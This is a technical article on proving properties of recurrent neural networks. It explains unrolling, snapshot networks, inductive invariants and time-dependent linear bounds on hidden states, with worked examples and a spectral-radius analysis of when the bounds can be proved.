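# Proving properties of recurrent neural networks by induction: time-dependent bounds on hidden states and k-induction

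## Recurrent networks, verification queries and proof by induction

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each element to the next. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition, machine translation and the control of machines that observe only part of their surroundings. The hidden state lets an early input affect a much later output, which makes the network hard to check. Testing covers only the sequences that are tried. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every sequence in a specified set. Such a proof concerns a single pass from input to output if the network has no memory, but for a recurrent network it must cover many passes, sometimes with no limit on their number.

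To prove a claim about every whole number by induction, mathematicians show that it holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) applied induction to recurrent networks in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. They guess a bound on each hidden neuron, then use an existing verifier for feedforward networks to check that if the bounds hold at one time step, they also hold at the next.

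### The recurrent layer

In the simplest kind of RNN, the hidden neurons at time step t compute

h^t = ReLU(W x^t + H h^(t−1) + b), with h^0 = 0.

Here x^t is the input vector at step t and h^t is the vector of hidden values. The matrix W weights the inputs, the matrix H weights the hidden values from the previous step, and b is a constant vector. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is applied to each neuron separately. Training fixes W, H and b, which stay the same at every step. A hidden neuron's *memory value* is its value at the previous step, or 0 at the first step. A final linear layer usually turns h^t into the output.

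Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden neuron, where both weights are 1, b is 0 and the output equals the hidden value. The neuron adds the new input to its memory value and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Time step | Input | Memory value | Sum | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
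| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

At the fourth step the ReLU replaces −2 with 0, the neuron's initial value, so the neuron responds to further inputs exactly as it would have at the start.

### Verification queries

A verification query for an RNN has four parts: a constraint P on the inputs, the network N, a constraint Q on the outputs, and a horizon T, the largest number of time steps it covers. Q describes the failure, so it is the negation of the property to be proved. SAT (satisfiable) means some assignment of values meets all the constraints, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means no such assignment exists, which proves the property.

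For example, a small memoryless network computes ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). To check whether its output stays below 20 whenever x ≤ 5, a verifier searches for an x ≤ 5 with an output of at least 20. This query is SAT because x = −10 gives exactly 20.

Suppose every input to the one-neuron RNN lies between −3 and 3, T = 5, and failure means an output of at least 16 at some step. Each step can add at most 3, so the output after five steps is at most 15 and the query is UNSAT. With a threshold of 15, the query would be SAT because five inputs of 3 produce an output of 15.

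Queries of this kind are hard even for feed-forward networks, which have no memory. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming settles the query quickly. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that n neurons allow 2^n combinations, and a naive solver may have to go through them all. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which implies that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

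Their proof had gaps. For instance, they argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess an input and check it, but they didn't show that a suitable input of polynomial size always exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, closed this gap by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive instead of guessing the input. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the number of ReLUs is the main thing to check before enlarging a network.

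Worst cases are not typical cases, though. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft with 300 ReLU neurons each.

### Unrolling

One way to verify an RNN is to *unroll* it into a feed-forward network by making T copies, one per time step, and connecting the hidden neurons of each copy to the next copy, where the memory values used to enter. The unrolled network takes the whole sequence at once and computes exactly what the RNN computes, so the verifier's answer is exact for sequences of up to T steps, but it gives no information about step T+1. For example, the query above, with its threshold of 16, is UNSAT for five steps and SAT for six, because six inputs of 3 produce 18. Verification also gets harder as T grows, because unrolling an RNN with n memory values adds (T−1)·n neurons. Sixteen hidden neurons over eight steps become 128 ReLUs,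 which have 2^128 combinations of cases, compared with 65,536 for a single step.

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) proposed this construction and proved it exact. They tried it on a network with 16 hidden units trained to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The query used a piecewise linear approximation of the pendulum's physics. They checked whether the pendulum, starting from a range of positions at or slightly to the right of vertical, could end up more than a given angle to the left after n steps. For three steps and an angle of π/70 (about 0.045 radians), the tool found that it could. With the pendulum initially upright and at rest, the network pushed left every time and the pendulum reached −0.046 radians.

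The longest queries covered eight steps, and they were built in two layouts. The first layout carries the raw inputs forward. In this layout, a one-step query had 273 variables and an eight-step query had 4,970, far more than an eightfold increase, because each of the network's decisions needs its own unrolling of the history up to that point. The second layout multiplies all the inputs by their weights at the start and carries the products forward. Its eight-step queries reached 11,130 variables and took between four and twelve minutes each, compared with about 0.7 seconds in the first layout. However, a query's size is only a rough guide to how long it takes. One seven-step query in the first layout took 32 seconds, far longer than the corresponding eight-step query.

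Eight steps is a short sequence. Jacoby and colleagues note that sequences in real applications can run to hundreds of steps, and a controller may have no last step. For sequences of unlimited length, no algorithm can answer every query. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives a proof that it is undecidable whether an RNN with a ReLU hidden layer and a sigmoid output scores at least one half on any finite string. A method that covers unlimited time will therefore sometimes fail to reach an answer.

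### Safety, liveness and invariants

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty much earlier, in programs with loops. They describe such a program as a *transition system*, which consists of a set of states, an initial state, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. An RNN is also a transition system. Its state consists of the hidden values and the time step, and a first state can be followed by a second if some permitted input takes the network from the first to the second.

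Properties of transition systems come in two basic kinds. A *safety property* rules out a bad event, such as an output above 15. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this precise in *Defining Liveness*. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A *liveness property* requires a good event to happen eventually, such as the hidden value returning to 0. No finite stretch of execution can violate it, since the good event might still happen later.

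Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, "the hidden value returns to 0 within ten steps" is a safety property because ten steps without a zero are enough to show that it is false. Proving a safety property requires an invariant, whereas proving a liveness property requires an argument that something cannot go on forever, typically based on a quantity that keeps decreasing and has a lower bound.

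An *inductive invariant* is a condition on states that holds at the start and that every single transition preserves. By induction it then holds in every reachable state. If no state that satisfies it is bad, the system is safe. The catch is that a condition can be true of every reachable state and still fail to be inductive. Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, an account of an algorithm for checking hardware designs, shows this with a loop of three lines:

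```
x, y := 1, 1
while *:
    x, y := x + 1, y + x
```

The star means that the loop may run any number of times, and both assignments use the old values of x and y. The program passes through (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), (5, 11) and so on, so y ≥ 1 is always true. However, the induction step fails if we assume only that y ≥ 1 before the loop body runs. The state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies this assumption, but the next state is x = 0, y = 0, which violates y ≥ 1.

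The state (−1, 1) is a *counterexample to induction*: it satisfies the candidate invariant and its successor does not. The program never gets there. But the induction step assumes nothing about a state beyond the candidate itself, so it cannot tell (−1, 1) from a state that really occurs. (Some authors define the term more widely. In *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022), the violation may come several steps later.)

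The usual fix is to strengthen the candidate until it excludes the state that makes the induction step fail. Here, also requiring x ≥ 0 is enough. This condition is inductive by itself, since a nonnegative number stays nonnegative when 1 is added, and it ensures that y never decreases. Another option is k-induction, which assumes several consecutive safe steps instead of one.

Strengthening is harder when neither condition is inductive on its own. Bradley gives an example by changing the loop body to x, y := x + y, y + x. The condition x ≥ 0 then fails from (0, −1), and y ≥ 1 fails from (−1, 1) as before, but the two together are inductive. Hidden neurons that read one another's memory values can depend on each other in the same way, so that a bound on one neuron can be proved only together with a bound on its neighbour.

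### A bound in place of the exact state

In the one-neuron network, with inputs between −3 and 3 and a horizon of five steps, the output never exceeds 15, but the property "the output is at most 15" is not inductive. An output of 15 at step 2 satisfies the property, and an input of 3 then raises the output to 18 at step 3, which is still within the horizon. The real network's output can be at most 6 at step 2, but the property cannot express this limit because it does not mention time.

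The bound can grow with time, so that at step t the memory value is at most 3(t−1). At step 1, the memory value and the bound are both 0. If the bound holds at step t, the new hidden value is at most 3(t−1) + 3 = 3t. This becomes the memory value at step t+1, where the bound is also 3t. The bound therefore holds for every t, and the proof needs no fixed horizon. The safety property follows because, up to step 5, the memory value is at most 12 and the input adds at most 3, so the output stays below 16.

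Unrolling represents the hidden state exactly but adds another copy of the network for every time step. Induction instead uses a bound on the hidden state, which a single feed-forward query can check for all time steps at once by treating the memory values as ordinary inputs.

Several newer tools take an approach in between, carrying a set of possible hidden states forward from one step to the next. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a method that can compute these sets exactly for ReLU networks, though it relaxes some of the ReLUs to keep the sets manageable. When a tool approximates the sets, the errors pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) addresses this by splitting the intervals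 that cause most of the error. Both the exact and approximate methods still work step by step up to some horizon.

Bounding each neuron separately by induction can lose the relationship between their values, even with only two neurons. Suppose the first neuron adds the input to its memory value and the second subtracts it, each with a ReLU, and inputs lie between −3 and 3. Both memory values obey the bound 3(t−1), so at step 2 the bounds allow both to be 3. No input produces that state, because a positive first input raises the first neuron and leaves the second at 0, and a negative one does the reverse. Suppose the query is whether both hidden values can be at least 3 at step 2. In the real network they cannot, but a verifier given only the bounds answers SAT, because it can choose memory values of 3 and 3 with an input of 0.

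Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call such combinations spurious hidden states and regard the resulting false alarms as a serious weakness of methods that bound each neuron separately. Every state the network can reach lies inside a valid bound, so an UNSAT answer holds for the real network. After a SAT answer, someone still has to check whether the network can reach the state that violates the property.

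## Turning the hidden state into a bounded input

Within a single time step, an RNN is an ordinary feed-forward network, connected to earlier steps only through its memory values. Jacoby and colleagues remove this connection by treating the memory values as inputs that can take any value within a bound. They prove separately that the bound covers every memory value the network can produce.

### The snapshot network

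The construction has four steps:

1. Add an input neuron for the time step t. It has no connections to other neurons and appears only in constraints.
2. Replace each memory value with an input neuron, connected to the hidden neurons with the same weights as before.
3. Constrain the inputs with the original input constraint, the time limits 1 ≤ t ≤ T, and an invariant that bounds each memory value as a function of t.
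4. Keep the output constraint as it is.

Jacoby and colleagues call the result a *snapshot network* because an assignment to its neurons describes the RNN at one moment. If m is the vector of memory values, the hidden layer computes ReLU(Wx + Hm + b). The weights don't change, since placing W and H side by side gives a single matrix that multiplies the vector formed by stacking x on m. Bollig defines the recurrent layer directly as a feed-forward layer whose input is the old hidden state stacked on the current input vector.

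For the one-neuron RNN, the snapshot network has five neurons: t, the memory value m, the input x, the hidden neuron h and the output y. Only h has a ReLU. Unrolling the same RNN gives 15 neurons and five ReLUs over five steps, and 300 neurons and 100 ReLUs over 100 steps. The snapshot network is the same size for every horizon because a longer horizon changes only T in the constraint on t.

Even without unrolling the network, the work can grow with the number of time steps. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, carry the exact set of reachable hidden states forward without unrolling. But each ReLU can split a set in two, so with n hidden neurons there can be 2^(Tn) sets after T steps. The snapshot network avoids this growth because it contains no record of how a hidden state arose, but that omission also allows the spurious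 hidden states described earlier.

### The step check and the property check

The verifier answers two queries about the snapshot network. The queries below are for the one-neuron RNN with inputs between −3 and 3 and a horizon of five steps, where an output of at least 16 counts as a failure.

| | Step check | Property check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 | −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 |
| Time | t ≥ 1 | 1 ≤ t ≤ 5 |
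| Memory value | m ≤ 3(t−1) | m ≤ 3(t−1) |
| Network | h = ReLU(x + m) | y = h = ReLU(x + m) |
| The verifier looks for | h > 3t | y ≥ 16 |

The step check searches for a single step that breaks the bound. One pass through the network is enough, because the hidden values at step t are the memory values at step t+1. We get the bound for the next step by replacing m with h and t with t+1, which gives h ≤ 3((t+1)−1) = 3t. The query contains the negation of this bound, h > 3t.

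This query is UNSAT because the ReLU outputs either x + m, which is at most 3t, as before, or 0, which is at most 3t since t is at least 1.

Jacoby and colleagues write this query without the condition t ≥ 1 or any other limit on t. Read literally, their version is SAT. At t = −1 the bound requires m ≤ −6, so even an input of 3 gives a negative sum, and the hidden value is 0, which exceeds 3t = −3. Adding t ≥ 1 removes this meaningless case and doesn't weaken the proof, since the induction starts at step 1. Requiring m ≥ 0 would also work, because m can only lie between 0 and 3(t−1) if t is at least 1.

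The property check is UNSAT too, because the bound limits the output to 15 up to step 5.

This example needs only an upper bound, but in general each memory value also gets a lower bound, so the template is α_l(t−1) ≤ m ≤ α_u(t−1). Lower bounds matter when a memory value has a negative weight. If the neuron computed ReLU(x − m) and m had only an upper bound, m = −1000 would be allowed and the hidden value could reach 1003. With m ≥ 0, the hidden value is at most 3.

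If a layer has several recurrent neurons, each may read the others' memory values. The verifier therefore assumes all the bounds at step t and looks for a step that breaks any of them. It can use a separate query for each bound or one query that joins the violations with "or". Allowing "or" does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Bollig proves that satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas without "for all" that combine ReLU networks and linear inequalities using "and" and "or". Each of the two checks is therefore decidable, though possibly slow. The original question can be undecidable when sequences have unlimited length, and the checks can be easier because they do not always answer it.

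### Why two UNSAT answers prove the property

Jacoby and colleagues state as a lemma that if the bound is an invariant and the property check is UNSAT, the original RNN query is also UNSAT. They omit the proof, which is a short induction. The version below also includes the step check.

For any permitted input sequence x^1, x^2, ..., let m^t be the memory values at step t, so that m^1 = 0 and m^(t+1) = h^t.

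- **Start.** At t = 1 the memory values are 0 and satisfy the bound. With the linear template this is true for any slopes, because α(t−1) is 0 when t = 1.
- **Step.** Suppose m^t satisfies the bound at step t. Then t, x^t and m^t meet the input constraints of the step check, and the snapshot network computes the same h^t from them as the RNN does. Since the step check is UNSAT, h^t cannot break the bound for step t+1. But h^t is m^(t+1), so the bound holds at step t+1.
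- **Property.** By induction the bound holds at every step. If the output were bad at some step t ≤ T, then t, x^t and m^t would satisfy the property check. That check is UNSAT, so the output is never bad within the horizon.

### What the other answers mean

The verifier can give four combinations of answers. The examples in the table use the one-neuron RNN with a horizon of five steps. The slope is the coefficient of t−1 in the bound, and a failure is an output at or above the threshold. The largest output the RNN can produce in five steps is 15.

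| Step check | Property check | Conclusion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | UNSAT | The property holds up to the horizon | Slope 3, threshold 16 |
| UNSAT | SAT | The bound is true, but the property may be true or false | Slope 4, threshold 16 (true); slope 3, threshold 15 (false) |
| SAT | UNSAT | The bound would be tight enough, but it is unproved | Slope 2, threshold 16 (true); slope 2, threshold 12 (false) |
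| SAT | SAT | The bound is unproved and would not be tight enough anyway | Slope 2, threshold 11 (false) |

The second row causes the most trouble. With slope 4, the step check is UNSAT because 4(t−1) + 3 is less than 4t. In the property check, however, the verifier can set t = 5, m = 16 and x = 0, which gives an output of 16. This is a false alarm, because the real memory value at step 5 is at most 12. With slope 3 and threshold 15, the verifier can set t = 5, m = 12 and x = 3. This alarm is genuine, because four inputs of 3 produce the memory value of 12.

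In both cases, the verifier returns only a time, a memory value and one input, without the earlier inputs that would lead to that memory value. Finding out whether such inputs exist is another verification problem about the RNN.

Invariants scale better than unrolling, but Tran and colleagues say the main drawback of invariants is that the result can be "unknown" because approximation errors accumulate over time. With the slope of 4, for example, the bound exceeds the largest real memory value by t−1, which is 4 at step 5 and 99 at step 100.

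Small details of the template can also decide whether a proof succeeds. Jacoby and colleagues multiply the slope by t−1 because the memory value at step t is the hidden value from step t−1. The bound m ≤ 3t is also true at the start and also passes the step check. But it allows a memory value of 15 at step 5, and therefore an output of 18, so the property check with threshold 16 becomes SAT. (Their pseudocode for networks with several layers uses this looser form.)

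The third row shows why the step check is necessary. With slope 2, the memory value at step 5 is at most 8 under the bound and the output at most 11, so the property check with threshold 12 is UNSAT. But the bound is false, since four inputs of 3 produce an output of 12. The step check detects this because, from m = 2(t−1), an input of 3 leads to 2t+1, which is above the limit of 2t.

Jacoby and colleagues raise the upper slope when the step check returns SAT and lower it when the property check does. They describe a bound that fails the step check as too tight. That is a reasonable guide for the search, but such a bound may still hold for every state the RNN can reach, as it does in one of their examples, which has two recurrent layers.

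### Time as a real number

Feed-forward verifiers treat inputs as real numbers, so t can be 2.5 in a query even though the RNN has no such step. The proof is still valid because it covers every whole-numbered step. But the verifier can also report a false counterexample, one that occurs only at a fractional t.

Suppose the inputs satisfy both x ≤ 2t and x ≤ 7 − 2t. The largest permitted input is 2 at step 1, 3 at step 2 and 1 at step 3, and it keeps falling from there. The input never exceeds 3 at an integer step, so the one-neuron RNN preserves the bound 3(t−1) at every such step. But the step check is SAT because the constraints allow an input of 3.5 at t = 1.75. A slope of 3.5 passes the check but gives a looser bound.

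### Properties that mention time

In the basic construction, the same input constraint applies at every step, and a failure at any step counts. Jacoby and colleagues call such properties *time-agnostic*. The construction can't express a condition such as "the second input is at least 10 at step 7", because the constraint must apply at any step the verifier checks.

Since t is an input neuron, however, the constraints can depend on it. Inputs can have limits that change linearly with time, such as 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t. Output constraints can also be linear in t, or apply to a single step. Piecewise linear constraints such as max(x_1, x_2) ≥ 5t are possible with some extra neurons. Other constraints need a conservative piecewise linear approximation.

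For example, suppose we want to check whether the one-neuron RNN can output 10 or more at step 3. With the usual limits 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, the property check is SAT, since the output can be 12 at step 4. Adding t = 3 limits the memory value to 6 and the output to 9, so the query becomes UNSAT. The extra condition belongs only in the property check, because the step check must still cover steps 1 and 2 for the induction to reach step 3.

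An output limit that grows with time can remove the need for a horizon. For example, if failure means an output above 3t, the property check is UNSAT for every t ≥ 1.

### Several recurrent layers

When one recurrent layer feeds another, the second layer's inputs are the first layer's hidden values, so a bound on the second depends on a bound on the first. Jacoby and colleagues therefore prove a bound for the first layer, assume it while proving one for the second, and continue layer by layer. They then check the property, assuming all the bounds together.

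Their example has two recurrent neurons in a row, with every weight equal to 1:

h_1 = ReLU(x + m_1), h_2 = ReLU(h_1 + m_2), y = h_2.

Inputs again lie between −3 and 3 and the horizon is five steps, but failure now means an output of at least 60. The first neuron is the same as before, so m_1 ≤ 3(t−1) and h_1 ≤ 3t. The proposed bound for the second neuron is m_2 ≤ 9(t−1). At step 5 these bounds limit the output to at most 15 + 36 = 51, so the property check is UNSAT.

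They justify the second bound by adding up the largest values the first neuron can have. After t steps, h_2 is at most 3 + 6 + … + 3t = 3t(t+1)/2. This is at most 9t when t ≤ 5, so the bound holds up to the horizon.

But the step check covers only one step, so it can't use this argument, which relies on the whole history. At step 4 the verifier can choose m_1 = 9, m_2 = 27 and x = 3. Then h_1 is 12 and h_2 is 39, above the limit of 36, so the step check is SAT. In the real network m_2 is at most 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 at step 4, so the RNN never reaches this counterexample to induction.

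A larger slope s passes the step check at time t if s(t−1) + 3t ≤ st, that is, if s ≥ 3t. To extend the bound to step 5, the check must pass for t = 1 to 4, so s must be at least 12. A slope of 12 allows m_2 to reach 48 at step 5 and the output to reach 63, so the property check is SAT. The real output never exceeds 45 in five steps, but these two checks cannot prove that it stays below 60 if the bound on m_2 has the form s(t−1). The lowest whole-number threshold they can prove it stays below is 64.

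### Where the horizon matters

The one-neuron bound holds for sequences of every length, because its step check puts no upper limit on t. The property check still needs its horizon, since the output can reach 18 at step 6.

Jacoby and colleagues include a horizon in every property query. They also fix one when they search for slopes in layers with several recurrent neurons, because the solver that proposes the slopes is given separate constraints for each step up to T. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which seeks guarantees for inputs of any length, therefore counts this method among those with a horizon fixed in advance.

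A bound can hold beyond the time horizon used to find it. Once the slopes are known, the verifier can repeat the step check with t ≥ 1 as the only time constraint. If the answer is UNSAT, the bound holds at every step, however the slopes were found. The one-neuron bound passes this check. In the two-layer example, no fixed slope can pass because the second neuron's slope must be at least 3t at every step t.

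## When a linear bound can survive every step

In the one-neuron network, a slope of 3 passes the step check at every time step, but in the two-layer example no fixed slope for the second neuron does. For a network with a single ReLU recurrent layer, a short calculation with the weights shows in advance whether any fixed slope will pass at every step. The calculation is elementary and uses standard facts about matrices, but it is not a published theorem about RnnVerify, the tool that Jacoby and colleagues built.

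### The condition on the slopes

Suppose the layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + Hm + b) and the template is 0 ≤ m_i ≤ α_i(t−1) for each neuron i. The lower bound of 0 always holds, because memory values start at 0 and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Two quantities matter:

- c_i is the largest value that the input part of neuron i's sum, (Wx + b)_i, can take over all permitted inputs.
- H⁺ is the recurrent matrix H with its negative entries set to zero.

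The step check looks for a hidden value above α_i t. To make neuron i as large as possible, the verifier picks the input that gives c_i. It then sets each memory value with a positive weight to its upper limit α_j(t−1), and each one with a negative weight to 0. The resulting sum is c_i + (H⁺α)_i(t−1), so the step check is UNSAT at step t exactly when every neuron satisfies

c_i + (H⁺α)_i(t−1) ≤ α_i t.

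Both sides are affine in t, so each is a straight line when plotted against t. If one straight line is no higher than another at two points, the same is true everywhere in between. Testing t = 1 and t = T is therefore enough to cover every step from 1 to T.

If the check has no last step, t = 1 gives c_i ≤ α_i. For large t, the left-hand line must not be steeper than the right-hand one, which gives (H⁺α)_i ≤ α_i. These two conditions are also sufficient, since adding the first to t−1 copies of the second gives the inequality for step t. The slopes therefore pass at every step exactly when

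α ≥ c, α ≥ 0 and H⁺α ≤ α,

where each inequality holds entry by entry.

Jacoby and colleagues warn that their solver may become slow for large T because it uses separate constraints for every step. For a layer of this kind with fixed input limits, the constraints for the first and last steps are enough. Fractional values of t also satisfy the constraints here, because they lie between steps that do.

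From one step to the next, neuron i's bound rises by α_i, while the rising bounds on the memory values it reads can increase its sum by (H⁺α)_i. The condition H⁺α ≤ α requires the first increase to be at least as large as the second for every neuron. This can be met whenever the positive recurrent weights into each neuron add up to at most 1, because every neuron can then use the same slope, the largest c_i (or 0 if none is positive).

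### The spectral radius

Whether suitable slopes exist depends mainly on the *spectral radius* ρ of a matrix A, which is the largest absolute value of any of its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector that A only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Higham, in *What Is an M-Matrix?* (2021), also gives ρ as the limit of ‖A^k‖^(1/k) as k grows, where ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix. So ρ is the long-run growth factor when A multiplies a vector repeatedly.

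For a matrix without negative entries, ρ is an eigenvalue and has an eigenvector without negative entries. Meyer's textbook chapter *Perron-Frobenius Theory of Nonnegative Matrices* covers this result. ρ also lies between the smallest and largest row sums, which makes it easy to estimate. For instance, if every row of H⁺ adds up to 1.2, ρ is 1.2.

When every c_i is positive, there are three cases:

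| Spectral radius of H⁺ | Constant bound | Linear bound for all t | Linear bound for steps 1 to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Exactly 1 | None | Depends on the connections | Exists |
| Above 1 | None | None | Exists only if ρ < T/(T−1) |

"Exists" here means that the step check can prove the bound, so a bound that is true of the network can be missing from the table.

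### Below 1: a constant bound

A constant bound has the form 0 ≤ m ≤ β. It holds at the start, and it passes the step check if c + H⁺β ≤ β. When ρ < 1, the smallest β that satisfies this is

β = (I − H⁺)⁻¹c = c + H⁺c + (H⁺)²c + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term bounds the effect of the latest input, the second that of the input one step earlier, and so on. The sum is finite because the effects of old inputs die away. Butkovič, Schneider and Sergeev (2011), in *Z-matrix equations in max algebra, nonnegative linear algebra and other semirings*, cover the general equation x = Ax + b for nonnegative matrices. If every entry of b is positive, the equation has a nonnegative solution only when ρ(A) < 1, and the series then gives the least one.

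The entries of β also work as slopes, since β ≥ c and H⁺β ≤ β. A linear bound therefore exists whenever a constant one does, but it is looser in the long run. Take the neuron h = ReLU(0.5m + x) with inputs between −3 and 3. With c = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the constant bound is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 and the least slope is 3. The linear bound is tighter at steps 1 and 2, both bounds equal 6 at step 3, and the constant bound is tighter from step 4. By step 100 the linear bound allows a memory value of 297, although the actual value never reaches 6. A proof can use the smaller of the two bounds at each step.

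Xie and Alanwar derive a similar formula for networks in which each channel reads only its own previous value. If a channel has a fixed decay factor a between 0 and 1 and inputs of size at most u, its bound settles at u/(1−a). For a = 0.5 and u = 3, this is again 6.

Their work also shows how much the lower bound of 0 contributes. One of their examples has two values and no ReLU, and its recurrent matrix is 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). With inputs of size at most ε, the actual state stays within about 4.7ε of zero, but separate bounds on the two values grow without limit, as 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1). Because the values can be negative, a negative weight can also increase a sum, so the calculation has to use the absolute values of the weights, which gives a matrix with spectral radius 1.2.

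The same weights give much better bounds with a ReLU on each neuron. Memory values are then never negative, so the negative weight can only reduce a sum. H⁺ has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 0.6), and its spectral radius is 0.6. If c = 3 for both neurons, the constant bounds are 18.75 and 7.5.

### At 1: it depends on the connections

The original one-neuron network has H⁺ = 1. A linear bound with slope 3 works at every step, but no constant bound does, because repeated inputs of 3 raise the hidden value to 3t after t steps.

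With several neurons, the pattern of positive weights matters. The matrix H⁺ is *irreducible* if every neuron can influence every other, directly or through a chain of positive weights. In that case, the Perron–Frobenius theorem gives an eigenvector v with only positive entries, and H⁺v = v when ρ = 1. Scaling v up until each entry is at least the corresponding c_i gives a valid set of slopes.

Without such connections, slopes may not exist. Meyer uses the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) to show that the theorem can fail for a matrix that is not irreducible. If this were the recurrent matrix, the second neuron would add the first neuron's memory value to its own at every step. The slopes would then have to satisfy α_1 + α_2 ≤ α_2, which is impossible because α_1 is at least c_1, which is positive.

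A group here is either a single neuron or a set of neurons that all influence one another. In general, when ρ = 1 and every c_i is positive, slopes that work for all t exist exactly when no group with spectral radius 1 receives a positive weight from outside the group. A group with spectral radius 1 already carries everything it stores into the next step, so its bounds can't absorb an extra contribution that grows with time.

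Combining a linear bound on one neuron with a constant bound on another sometimes solves this. Consider a' = ReLU(a + b + x) and b' = ReLU(0.5b + x), where a and b are memory values, a' and b' are the new hidden values and x again lies between −3 and 3. If both bounds are linear, no pair of slopes works for all t, because the bound on b adds a growing amount to the bound on a at each step. But b never exceeds 6, so a gains at most 6 + 3 = 9 per step, and the bound a ≤ 9(t−1) passes the inductive step for every t.

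A similar condition applies to stacked layers. If the first layer's bound allows the input part of the second layer's sums to grow like γt, the second layer's slopes must satisfy γ + H⁺α ≤ α. For positive γ, this requires ρ < 1. The second neuron in the earlier two-layer example has ρ = 1, so no fixed slope worked there.

### Above 1: bounds with an expiry date

Suppose H⁺α ≤ α for some positive α. Multiplying by H⁺ repeatedly gives (H⁺)^k α ≤ α for every k, so the powers of H⁺ stay bounded. But if ρ > 1, these powers grow without limit, so no linear bound can pass the step check at every t.

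A finite horizon leaves some room. At t = T the condition is c + (T−1)H⁺α ≤ Tα. Because c is positive, this implies that

((T−1)/T) H⁺α < α.

For a matrix A without negative entries, a positive vector v with Av < v exists exactly when ρ(A) < 1 (*Diagonal Stability of Discrete-time k-Positive linear Systems with Applications to Nonlinear Systems*, 2021). Here A is (T−1)/T times H⁺, so slopes exist exactly when ρ(H⁺) < T/(T−1). This condition is sufficient because scaling up v makes v − Av large enough to cover c. The limit on ρ(H⁺) is 1.25 for T = 5 and about 1.053 for T = 20.

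These limits assume that the step check covers steps 1 to T, as the solver's constraints do. But checks up to step T−1 are enough to bound the memory values at step T, as in the two-layer example. Dropping the last check replaces T with T−1 in the condition, which raises the limit for a five-step horizon to about 1.33.

The neuron h = ReLU(1.1m + x), with inputs between −3 and 3, is an example near the limit. The step check at T requires 3 + 1.1α(T−1) ≤ αT, which simplifies to α(1.1 − 0.1T) ≥ 3.

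| Last step T | Least slope | Hidden value allowed at step T | Largest real hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 47.8 |
| 11 | None | No bound | 55.6 |

At T = 11 the required slope becomes infinite, although the real hidden value is still below 56. A slope of 5.1 gives a true bound for all eleven steps, but the step check can't prove it. The check allows memory values larger than the real ones, and the weight of 1.1 amplifies the excess.

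Adding neurons can cause the same problem even if every weight is small. In a layer of eight neurons where each reads four memory values with weight 0.3 and has no other positive recurrent weights, every row of H⁺ sums to 1.2. Slopes then exist up to T = 5 but not for T = 6.

The condition is less strict if some inputs contribute nothing. Butkovič and colleagues show that, for the equation x = Ax + b, only the groups that a positive entry of b can reach through the connections need a spectral radius below 1. For example, a neuron with a recurrent weight of 2 and c_i = 0 stays at 0 if it receives nothing from other neurons, and a bound of 0 proves this.

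### Two neurons that read each other

Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of choosing several slopes at once with this network:

a' = ReLU(a + b − x), b' = ReLU(−a + b + x), with x between −3 and 3.

The largest input contribution is 3 for both neurons, from x = −3 for a and x = 3 for b. The rows of H⁺ are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so ρ = 1. H⁺ is Meyer's matrix with the neurons in the opposite order. Again, no slopes work for all t.

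For steps 1 to T, let α be the slope for a and β the slope for b. Neuron b requires 3 + β(t−1) ≤ βt, so β must be at least 3. Neuron a requires 3 + (α + β)(t−1) ≤ αt, which simplifies to α ≥ 3 + β(t−1). With β = 3, the right-hand side is 3t, and it is largest at t = T. The least slopes are therefore 3T for a and 3 for b. Each longer horizon needs a larger slope for a, so no slope serves sequences of every length. (A bound on a that grows with t² would.)

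For this network, Jacoby and colleagues consider a horizon of three steps and slopes of 8 for a and 0 for b. They point out that 0 is too small for b, raise it to 2, and state that the bound on a can then no longer be proved. But the bound on a still holds for all three steps. With slopes of 8 and 2, the largest possible a' is 3 + 10(t−1) = 10t − 7, which is 23 at step 3, below the limit of 24. The bound first fails at step 4, where 33 exceeds 32.

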